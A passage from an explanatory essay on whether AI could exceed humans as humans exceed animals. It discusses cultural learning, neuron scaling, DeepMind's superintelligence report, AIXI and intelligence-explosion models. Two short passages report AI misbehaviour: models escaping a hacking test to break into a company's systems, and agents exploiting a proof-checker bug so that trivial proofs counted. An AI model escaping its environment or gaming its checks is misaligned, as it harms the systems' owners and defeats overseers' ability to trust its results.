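4. Perhaps, then, people are only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say 1.5 times as intelligent, and have an inborn capacity for language that no other species shares.
5. A species gains language only once, so the same step can't produce a second gain of that size.
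6. AI might therefore produce geniuses, but nothing as far beyond us as we seem to be beyond animals.

The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, since it has no unit. The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because a child raised among animals lacks nearly everything a human brain needs to develop. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a human brain can do. Even when animals grow up with people, trainers have failed to teach them many things that most humans learn, so there must be some difference between the brains.

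*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the common argument that AI will dominate humans because humans, being cleverer, dominate chimpanzees. That is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards kill them fairly often. The author knows of no general rule that the cleverest animal in a region controls it, and suspects that some qualitative divide separates humans from other animals. Another divide might separate AI from humans, but the author has seen no argument that would justify 90 per cent confidence in it.

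Several readers of the post thought the divide was cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to until it exceeds what anyone could work out alone. One of them noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago, the earliest known city 9,000 years ago and modern-style writing perhaps 5,000 years ago. Our species therefore spent 94 per cent of its history without farms. If people's brains were much the same throughout, as most writers on the subject assume, something else must explain the sudden change.

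According to another reader's summary of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, chimpanzees do better than people on some working memory tests and in some games where the best strategy is to choose at random. European explorers often died where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers had not learned the local techniques. Some isolated groups forgot how to make boats after their populations fell too low.

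Deutsch also thinks culture was decisive, but he combines this view with universality. He argues that nobody can copy a complicated new skill, such as making fire, without understanding what each action is for. He concludes that our ancestors could create explanations long before they made much progress. They used this ability to preserve what their elders knew, and their cultures trained children to be unable to deviate from it. On his account, the threshold and the rise of civilisation were hundreds of thousands of years apart.

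### Toddlers, apes and monkeys

If individual humans are only slightly cleverer than apes, young children should do about as well as apes on problems that culture doesn't help with. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this on 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). The children were about two and a half, too young to have been to school or learned to read. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reports that the apes were 3 to 21 years old and that the tests took five hours.

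The battery had 16 tasks, some about the physical world and others about dealing with other individuals. Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both species of ape on the social ones. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social test in which an experimenter demonstrated how to get food or a prize out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people's distinctive abilities come mainly from an early talent for taking part in a culture and exchanging knowledge within it.

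However, later results cast doubt on what the physical tasks measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and were surprised that their scores were largely comparable with those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the battery can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a macaque or a raven, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weak evidence of equal intelligence.

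The test also compared chimpanzees who were ten years old on average with toddlers, who were at the start of a long development. A ten-year-old child would do far better than a toddler on physical problems. The cultural explanation is that the older child has spent those years learning from other people, but the child's brain has also grown. A test of toddlers can't show how much learning and brain growth each contribute.

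### An enlarged primate brain

Counts of neurons also suggest that the human brain's design is not special. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, by Herculano-Houzel's research group, finds that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. Its mass and the share of its neurons in the cortex are what we would expect for a primate brain with that many neurons. It stands out only for having more neurons than any other primate brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* summarises this work as describing "a linearly scaled-up primate brain".

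*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. A human has 86 billion, about three times as many as a chimpanzee. The earlier table of animals uses a lower chimpanzee count of 22 billion, which makes the ratio about four. With 28 billion for the chimpanzee and the range of human counts that Goriely found, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.5. All of these ratios are far smaller than the ratio of 86,000 between humans and honeybees.

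This finding can support either side. If tripling an ape's brain was enough to produce a species that goes to the moon, tripling an AI's effective compute might have a similarly large effect. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute triples in about six months. But AI developers have already tripled it many times, and no single tripling has produced a change like the one from ape to human. Supporters of the cultural explanation would say that the extra neurons mattered because they made culture possible, and that most of our later gains came from culture. Neuron counts alone can't show which explanation is right, since brain size and culture grew together.

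### Bees that learn from other bees

The cultural argument is strongest if cumulative culture is something a species either has or lacks. Some biologists believe that only humans can learn from others what they could never have discovered by themselves. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) tested this part of cumulative culture in an insect. Their human example is splitting the atom, which nobody could do from scratch in one lifetime or even think of trying.

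The experiment used a small box with sugar solution under a transparent lid. To reach the sugar, a bee first had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned the lid. Only the second push brought a reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box, though one pushed a blue tab all the way.

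The researchers trained some bees to open the box, which took about two days per bee. The bees refused to touch the blue tab at first, so the researchers put a reward under it and later removed it. They then paired trained bees with untrained ones for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step. They had spent at most 13.3 hours with the boxes, while the colonies without a teacher had spent 36 or 72 hours.

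Some teachers squeezed past both tabs in one movement, while others pushed the tabs separately. All five bees that learned to open the box had watched a teacher use the first technique. Five other bees watched the second technique, and none of them learned. If the technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall in the first group about one time in twelve, so the technique may matter, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Only two of the five learners went on to open ten or more boxes in later sessions, the researchers' standard for proficiency.

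*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a simpler box, which some bees opened without a teacher, though less proficiently than bees that had one. The two-step box in the later experiment seems to have been too hard for bees to solve by themselves. People designed the solution and taught it to the first bees. The experiment shows that bees can learn a behaviour they would probably not have invented. For a cumulative culture, they would also have to invent improvements and pass these on repeatedly.

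Some of the ingredients of human culture exist in other animals. Pairs of pigeons found shorter routes home when researchers kept replacing one member of the pair, although a single pigeon could perhaps have found the same route. This makes an absolute divide between humans and animals less likely, but it doesn't explain why only humans have accumulated so much culture.

A simple model shows how a small difference could be enough. Suppose that each generation adds a fraction a to its stock of knowledge and forgets a fraction f. After t generations, the stock is

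N(t) = N(0) × (1 + a − f)^t.

A group that adds 4 per cent to its knowledge each generation and forgets 5 per cent has almost nothing left after a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years. If it instead adds 5 per cent and forgets 4, its knowledge grows about 21,000-fold over the same period. The individuals in the two groups could be nearly identical. The figures are invented, but they fit the isolated groups that forgot how to make boats, possibly because a smaller population pushed losses above gains.

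In this model, as in the cultural argument, a species' knowledge goes from shrinking to growing only once. But the rate of growth afterwards has no obvious upper limit, so a species that has already crossed this threshold could still fall far behind one that forgets less or learns faster.

The model also makes it less clear what the comparison with bees measures. A person raised alone on an island could not draft a lease or build a computer, and might be only moderately better than an ape at staying alive. The gap becomes vast when we compare a bee with a person who has inherited thousands of years of knowledge. To judge whether AI could exceed us by as much, we need to specify whether we are comparing it with one educated person or with everything humanity can do together.

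*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that comparing AI with individuals is a mistake because human intelligence is social and collective. That is a good reason to compare AI with groups of experts, as the DeepMind definition of superintelligence does. The paper also claims that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That claim is a poor basis for predicting a limit, since developers already run groups of AI agents that divide up tasks and message each other.

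### Copying what another mind has learned

If cumulative culture made humans powerful, AI may be able to accumulate culture much better than humans do. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and even a good teacher can't pass on everything. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* pointed out that an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. The copy would start with everything the original had learned, including skills that people can acquire only through years of practice.

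In the model above, perfect copying eliminates forgetting. With the same 5 per cent gain per generation, knowledge would grow 21,000-fold in about 200 generations rather than 1,000 generations, and an AI's generations could be far shorter than ours. But shorter generations might not each add 5 per cent, because some discoveries require experiments that take months or years.

Copying an AI is also easier than combining what its copies have learned. A thousand copies can each spend a day on a different problem and then exchange written notes, but it is hard to build one system with all the skills they acquired, because merging separately trained systems does not reliably preserve what each has learned. If engineers solved this problem, AI systems could share experience directly, whereas people can share it only by describing it. Genewein and colleagues discuss this and several other advantages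 of digital minds, which are covered below.

People disagree about whether the step from humans to AI would be of the same kind as the step from animals to humans. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says AI will probably transmit knowledge much better than people do, but leaves open how much this matters compared with the difference between transmitting knowledge and not transmitting it. One reader went further and said that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could only do it faster. Another imagined waking for one day each month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to be overwhelmed after a few such days by all that had changed. The sleeper would have a normal human brain and differ from everyone else only in having a thirtieth of the time.

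Current language models also depend heavily on human culture. Another reader suggested that even a researcher in 1950 with today's computers and code could have done little with a language model, because there was no internet to train it on. A system that only absorbed existing knowledge would run out of things to absorb. To have a cumulative culture of their own, AI systems would have to make discoveries that later systems learned and built on, without depending on people.

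The source of an AI's advantage could affect how easily people can control it. If the advantage comes from many copies pooling what they know, people could keep the copies apart and still get useful work from each one. They could also limit computing power or set rules for how the copies interact. Critics reply that a group of AIs far cleverer than any group of people would be as hard to oversee as a single superintelligence. Keeping the copies apart might prevent such a group from forming, but only as long as everyone who runs them is willing to give up the benefits of cooperation.

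## Google DeepMind's account of how far AI could exceed humans

Large groups of AI copies are also central to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Genewein and thirteen colleagues published on 10 June 2026. The details below come from the third version, dated 11 November 2026.

The Google DeepMind researchers ask how AI might keep developing after it matches a median person, whenever that happens, and what might stop that progress. For this analysis, they assume that people will have learned to keep such systems safe, but they warn that this is a major assumption.

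### The Legg-Hutter measure

Genewein and colleagues picture intelligence as a continuum with a definite upper end. The underlying measure is the Legg-Hutter score introduced earlier, which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π's score is the total reward it can expect in an environment μ, V(π, μ), weighted by 2^(−K(μ)) and summed over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. An environment combines a world that responds to the agent's actions with a rule for giving rewards, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

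Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and an average cannot weight them all equally. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), favouring simple environments also rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

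Suppose there were only three environments, whose programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The rewards below are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Environment | K | Weight | Bee | Human | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bargaining | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The human's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.70. The bee scores 0.475, and an agent with full marks everywhere would score 0.875. The human therefore scores about 1.5 times as high as the bee, and no agent could score more than 1.25 times as high as the human.

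These ratios depend on the choice of what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, because a program's length varies from one machine to another. One machine may have a short built-in command for something that takes a long program on another. If a different machine gave bargaining the 1-bit program and foraging the 3-bit one, the human would score 3.7 times as high as the bee, and full marks would be 1.7 times the human's score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) criticizes the measure because we can choose a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment we like. Legg and Hutter had suggested restricting the choice, for instance to the machine with the fewest internal states.

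Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length. That length appears in an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to about a million. Theorists often dismiss the problem because the length is fixed, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also point out that two agents with similar scores can be good at very different things, as long as neither has the maximum score.

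### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, which Hutter devised before the measure existed. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. In the toy example, it would give foraging, the maze and bargaining probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If its first observation ruled out foraging, the probabilities of the maze and bargaining would rise to 2/3 and 1/3. AIXI then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected total reward from each possible course of action, and takes the best. It will give up some reward now to learn something that should bring it more later, and it stops exploring once it has little left to learn.

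Provably, no agent does better than AIXI on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments count for more. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment. A program built for chess, for example, would beat AIXI at first, because AIXI would have to discover the rules. Since even AIXI has to find out which environment it is in, the true maximum in the toy example could be lower than 0.875.

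Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider every program, and no general method can tell which programs will ever finish running. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider the existing approximations impractical. AIXI's score on the intelligence measure is also incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests that the measure could be made computable by counting a program's running time as well as its length.

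AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, for example as a machine that somebody could unplug, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. In 2025, Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and about others like them.

Nobody has calculated a human's score or a bee's on the scale, so we don't know how far humans are from AIXI.

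### Ten thousand experts and ten years

Genewein and colleagues therefore define superintelligence by comparison with people. To qualify, a system must beat ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because the standard would otherwise keep rising as people's tools improved. In the extreme case, people without this limit could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

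They considered a second definition, in which a system is superintelligent if help from a large group of people would not improve its performance. They rejected it partly because it suggests that people would have no role left, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

If we take 30,000 as the number of experts, the definition describes 300,000 years of expert work, which the machine must surpass in a year or less. It must therefore work at least as fast as 300,000 experts together. That multiple is larger than the one for neurons, since a human brain has 86,000 times as many as a honeybee's. But one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it could meet the definition without any copy being cleverer than a person. That gap would differ in kind from the one between people and bees, because the definition assumes that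 people could at least attempt the same task in larger numbers and more slowly.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Many of an AI's advantages come from the fact that its program and memory exist as data, which any sufficiently powerful computer can run. Genewein and colleagues list six that increase as computers improve:

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can take in several books in seconds.
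- **Thinking speed.** More computing power lets a system carry out its steps faster or do more of them at once.
- **Memory.** A system can keep far more in mind at one time than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps while running, or spread its parts over several machines.
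- **Exact copying.** Besides running many copies at once, an AI's owners can store a copy, pause it and start it again.
- **Shared experience.** Identical copies can exchange the adjustments that training makes to their internal settings, as well as descriptions of what happened.

The last item partly addresses the difficulty of merging separately trained systems, because copies that share adjustments as they learn are less likely to diverge. But a recording of another agent's actions may not be enough to learn from, since it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

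People benefit from faster computers too, but their brains stay the same, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap from these six advantages to widen. Most of the advantages widen the gap in resources and in tasks performed. Memory could also affect understanding, because a system that could hold in memory the whole two-million-page theory imagined earlier would understand something no person could.

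Brains have some advantages over machines. They might use less energy, because computing with continuously varying signals can in principle be more efficient than digital computing. Neil Lawrence argues that people think in deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without this limit might never need such abstractions and so might never form them. Models trained on human writing seem able to use human abstractions, which weakens his argument. But it's still unclear whether they could form equally good ones by themselves.

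### Effective compute and the ratio of 86,000

Genewein and colleagues build their growth estimate from three trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. More efficient algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which has the same effect as owning three times as much hardware. Multiplied together, they give

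1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the team rounds down to 10. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

At the same rate, effective compute grows by the human-to-honeybee neuron ratio in about five years:

log₁₀(86,000) ≈ 4.9 years.

Genewein and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the arithmetic is ours. The neuron counts given earlier put the ratio between 64,000 and 160,000, but that range only changes the answer to between 4.8 and 5.2 years. The growth rate matters more. Algorithmic gains are sixfold a year rather than threefold according to some research, while spending could stop growing.

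| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Years to grow 86,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's rounded figure | 10 | 10 billion | 4.9 |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 | 33 trillion | 3.6 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 3.4 million | 7.6 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 | 58 | 28 |

Spending can't follow the trend for ten years, because it would have to rise about 9,500-fold. Even starting from $100 billion a year, it would reach $950 trillion a year, several times what the world economy now produces. To follow the trend for five years, spending would have to rise about 98-fold, to nearly $10 trillion a year, which is hard to imagine but well below current world output.

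In November 2026, the team's lead member returned to these numbers in *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026). The essay uses the term "cognitive industrialization" for a future in which thinking becomes a cheap industrial product. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* summarises the essay's example of a task that takes $1 billion of computing today but might cost about $1,000 in ten years. This millionfold saving would come from better hardware and algorithms, without more spending, and is close to the 3.4 million in the table.

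A Russian account, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), also estimates that, even with physical and economic limits, the total number of AI agents people could run would rise more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold in ten years. If spending stopped growing and hardware kept to its trend, algorithms would have to improve more than fivefold every year to reach the billionfold increase.

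### Why ability need not grow as fast

An 86,000-fold increase in effective compute doesn't mean that AI becomes 86,000 times as able. The figure is the ratio of neurons in a human brain to those in a bee's, and neuron counts are a poor guide to ability even between two animals. It also compares individual brains, while effective compute describes the world's whole supply. A larger supply might run bigger models or just more copies of the same one.

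Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on an image-recognition test from 2012, and finding how much less computing a newer program needs to reach it. The threefold yearly gain therefore means that the same result takes a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. A company could use the computing it saves to build something more capable, but the measurement doesn't show how much more capable it would be.

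Where researchers have studied this question, performance has often followed a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Suppose that the error is proportional to compute^(−0.05), an exponent chosen only for illustration. Multiplying compute by 86,000 would then leave 57 per cent of the original error:

86,000^(−0.05) ≈ 0.57.

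The practical effect of a 43 per cent fall in error depends on the task. It might let a system complete long projects that it previously failed at, or it might make no noticeable difference.

Another estimate uses the earlier comparison, which equates the spread of human IQs with a hundredfold increase in training compute. An 86,000-fold increase is about two and a half such steps, so it would move AI up by two and a half times the width of the human range. Nobody knows whether this relationship holds that far above human level. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether new abilities would grow in proportion to effective compute or each equal gain in ability would need exponentially more of it.

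The Google DeepMind researchers are more confident about the effect of running more copies. If the first AGI were so expensive that its owners could run only 1,000 copies, tenfold yearly growth would allow 100 million copies after five years, or one million running a hundred times as fast, even if the AI never improved. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to superintelligence.

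### Four pathways beyond human level

The first of the four pathways Genewein and colleagues describe is to continue with larger models, more data and more computing. One can think of learning as a search through possible explanations and planning as a search through possible futures, so more computing allows more search. But searching every possibility is impractical even in chess, where the best programs are strong because they skip unpromising moves. More computing power therefore has to come with better methods, which are harder to forecast.

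Data could run short before computing power does. Developers may use up the supply of high-quality text later this decade, and a model trained naively on its own output can stop improving or get worse. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero shows a way around this problem. It searched for moves better than its neural network's first choice, trained on those moves, and became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. But chess and Go have clear winners, and much of what people do has no such test. Other obstacles are cost and the time that large systems spend moving data between chips.

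A second pathway is a change in the basic method of building AI. Today's developers mostly train a model to predict text, refine it in several further stages, and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method is not enough even for AGI. Researchers are trying to add missing abilities, such as continuing to learn after release and making reliable decisions. If these additions aren't enough, developers might need a different kind of hardware or training, but nobody can predict when someone will come up with it.

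New ideas also tend to get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many extra people takes years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many of them for the same money in about 15 months. They admit that the tenfold figure wrongly includes growth in spending. Without it, growth is 4.5-fold a year and the wait is about 23 months, which is still short. But these AI systems would also need laboratories and experiments, which can't be copied like software.

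On the third pathway, large groups of AGIs achieve things that none of them could achieve alone, as people do now in companies and research institutes. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. On the other hand, human groups benefit from members who know different things, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Large groups also spend more effort on coordination, and falsehoods can spread through them.

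An incident in July 2026 suggests how much AI can do just by using many agents. OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, points out that Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 operations in four and a half days and found the techniques ordinary, though the scale was new. Hacking suits this approach because many agents can try different attacks at once, and it is immediately obvious when one succeeds. Extra agents would help much less with a problem that requires one long chain of thought.

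The fourth pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms, each with a parallel in human history. First, AI systems can rewrite the code and chip designs used to make later systems, much as evolution changed our genes, but faster. Second, they can produce proofs, tools and data so that later systems don't have to repeat the work, as people have done with books. Third, they can specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation, just as Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming, even with all the right books.

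Self-improvement depends on telling whether a new system is better than the old one. This evaluation problem becomes acute above human level, where there are no human results for comparison. The November version lists it among seven possible obstacles to progress, while 一色 counted six in the June version.

In 2026, Paglieri and colleagues ran a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on other unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have concluded that the group was getting better at mathematics.

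The seventh obstacle is a deliberate slowdown. After serious accidents or a public backlash, governments might limit how capable AI can become. Genewein and colleagues think competition between countries could override such limits.

### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a member of the DeepMind team, has proposed that AI systems trained on human writing may be unable to form basic concepts that people don't already have. He calls this obstacle the abstraction barrier, and it bears directly on the comparison with bees. In his view, someone who has experienced the physical world has to turn it into symbols before a computer can use them.

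Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has proposed a fairer version of the test, in which an AI would have to come up with general relativity using only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not do this.

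The first version proves little by itself, because no single person went from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries, and they could run experiments. In a fair comparison, the AI would have similar opportunities.

The team's review of creativity is better evidence. It uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between new combinations of familiar ideas, discoveries within an existing framework, and the creation of new frameworks. In 2016, AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with a move that proved highly effective, which was a discovery within the rules of Go. Genewein and colleagues think one can argue that AI's achievements so far, including new proofs and predicted protein structures, belong mostly to the first two kinds. Inventing a game like Go, or a theory like relativity, would belong to the third.

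If Lerchner is right, a future AI might far exceed people in speed, memory and numbers while thinking entirely in concepts that people could learn. The gap in understanding would be much smaller than the gap between people and bees, which lack most of our concepts. Large groups of such systems could still meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. To get past the barrier, an AI might have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, so its progress would depend on how quickly it could do experiments.

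### Limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. No signal can travel faster than light. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a limited space with limited energy can hold only a limited amount of information. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some things remain unpredictable. Some mathematical questions can't be answered by any program, and others would take too long to answer.

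A rough calculation suggests that the energy limit does not rule out a very large gap in computing resources between AI and humans. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that ran on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain, could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If we assume that each operation erases a thousand bits, it could do at most 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Carlsmith's range for the brain, used earlier in the bee study, is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these assumptions, the energy limit would allow a machine to do between 70 and 700,000 times as much computing as a brain with the same power. A data centre can also use millions of times as much power as a brain.

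Time is a more serious constraint. Cells divide and chemicals react at their own speed, and a computer can replace an experiment only if it can simulate the process accurately enough. Suppose a ten-year project includes two years of experiments that have to follow one another. Even a superintelligence could not meet DeepMind's target of a tenth of the time, or one year, unless it found a way to do without some of those experiments.

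Mathematical limits often matter less in practice than they seem to. No superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, because the search required is impossibly large, but existing programs already beat every human without it. Showing that a practical achievement is out of reach would require proving that even good approximations are too hard to find, and theorists know much less about the difficulty of approximation than about the difficulty of exact solutions. Genewein and colleagues therefore can't say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or unify physics.

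### What remains undecided

Genewein and colleagues make one forecast, with low confidence. They think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at human level, because several of the obstacles would have to be impassable at once. They think AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence, though a sudden jump through self-improvement remains possible. They also say that reaching superintelligence within a decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". This is a weak claim, since it can be true of an event with a 10 per cent probability.

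The Google DeepMind researchers leave open how far groups of AIs can outperform their individual members, and on which tasks. They also don't know whether the jagged profile of AI's abilities is a deep property of intelligence or appears only because AI is compared with people. They doubt that people who gave a superintelligence only everyday tasks would recognise it as one.

Published responses have been friendly so far. The newsletter Faster, Please! calls the paper "serious" in the title of its article, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. 一色 only half believes that superintelligence will follow AGI, but thinks the events of summer 2026 make the idea harder to dismiss. A basic weakness is that Genewein and colleagues pair every obstacle with something that might overcome it but attach no probabilities to either, so almost any outcome, from a long stall to an intelligence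 explosion, would be consistent with the paper. Their estimate of effective compute is much easier to check, since anyone can compare it with each year's hardware prices, spending and algorithmic gains.

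## Forecasts of how soon a large gap would follow human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues leave open how fast AI would improve once it passed human level. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate this, mostly by asking how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did the work. Their estimates don't depend on when human-level AI will arrive, so someone could expect it in 2030 and still expect slow progress afterwards.

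### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual starting point is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
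4. Those machines could design better ones still.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good did not state the fourth step. He also started with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so his argument explains how an existing gap might widen but not how one would first appear. A machine that only matched its designers would add no more to the work than another human designer would.

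The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better again, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine improves on the last, but none is more than 22 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires the machines to get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

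In 2012 Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, so their speed would grow without limit in less than four years. But a researcher running a thousand times as fast would have the same ideas as before, only sooner. Outside observers would still see a huge gap in tasks performed, and the extra speed would make it possible to master some very long subjects, such as the two-million-page theory imagined earlier.

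### How much each doubling of research brings

Recent models of an intelligence explosion depend mainly on one number, usually called r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. When r is exactly 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

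Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case above 1. Their authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They write A for the quality of AI software and assume that it improves at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Averaging published estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training.

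The table compares this case with two others. The bottom row uses an r of 0.83, an estimate from the history of computer chess. It keeps β the same and lowers λ to match, so each doubling takes about 1.13 times as long as the last.

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 9th | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| r = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41 |
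| r = 0.83 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 68 |

Nine doublings make the software about 500 times as efficient. In the top row, this takes 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. In the bottom row, it takes nearly six years, and progress slows to about a third of today's pace.

A human brain has 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee's. For AI efficiency, as distinct from ability, to grow by the same factor, it would have to double 16.4 times. That would take about a year and a half with r at 1.39, six years with r at 1, and eighteen years with r at 0.83. A fairly small change in r therefore greatly changes how soon a gap of this size would open.

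The pace in the top row can't last long. If each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months, and software would become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues accept that the formula breaks down at that extreme, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. A practical problem would arise much earlier, because the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and large training runs can take three months or more. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to improve existing models without retraining them, or make training much faster.

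### Whether r is above 1

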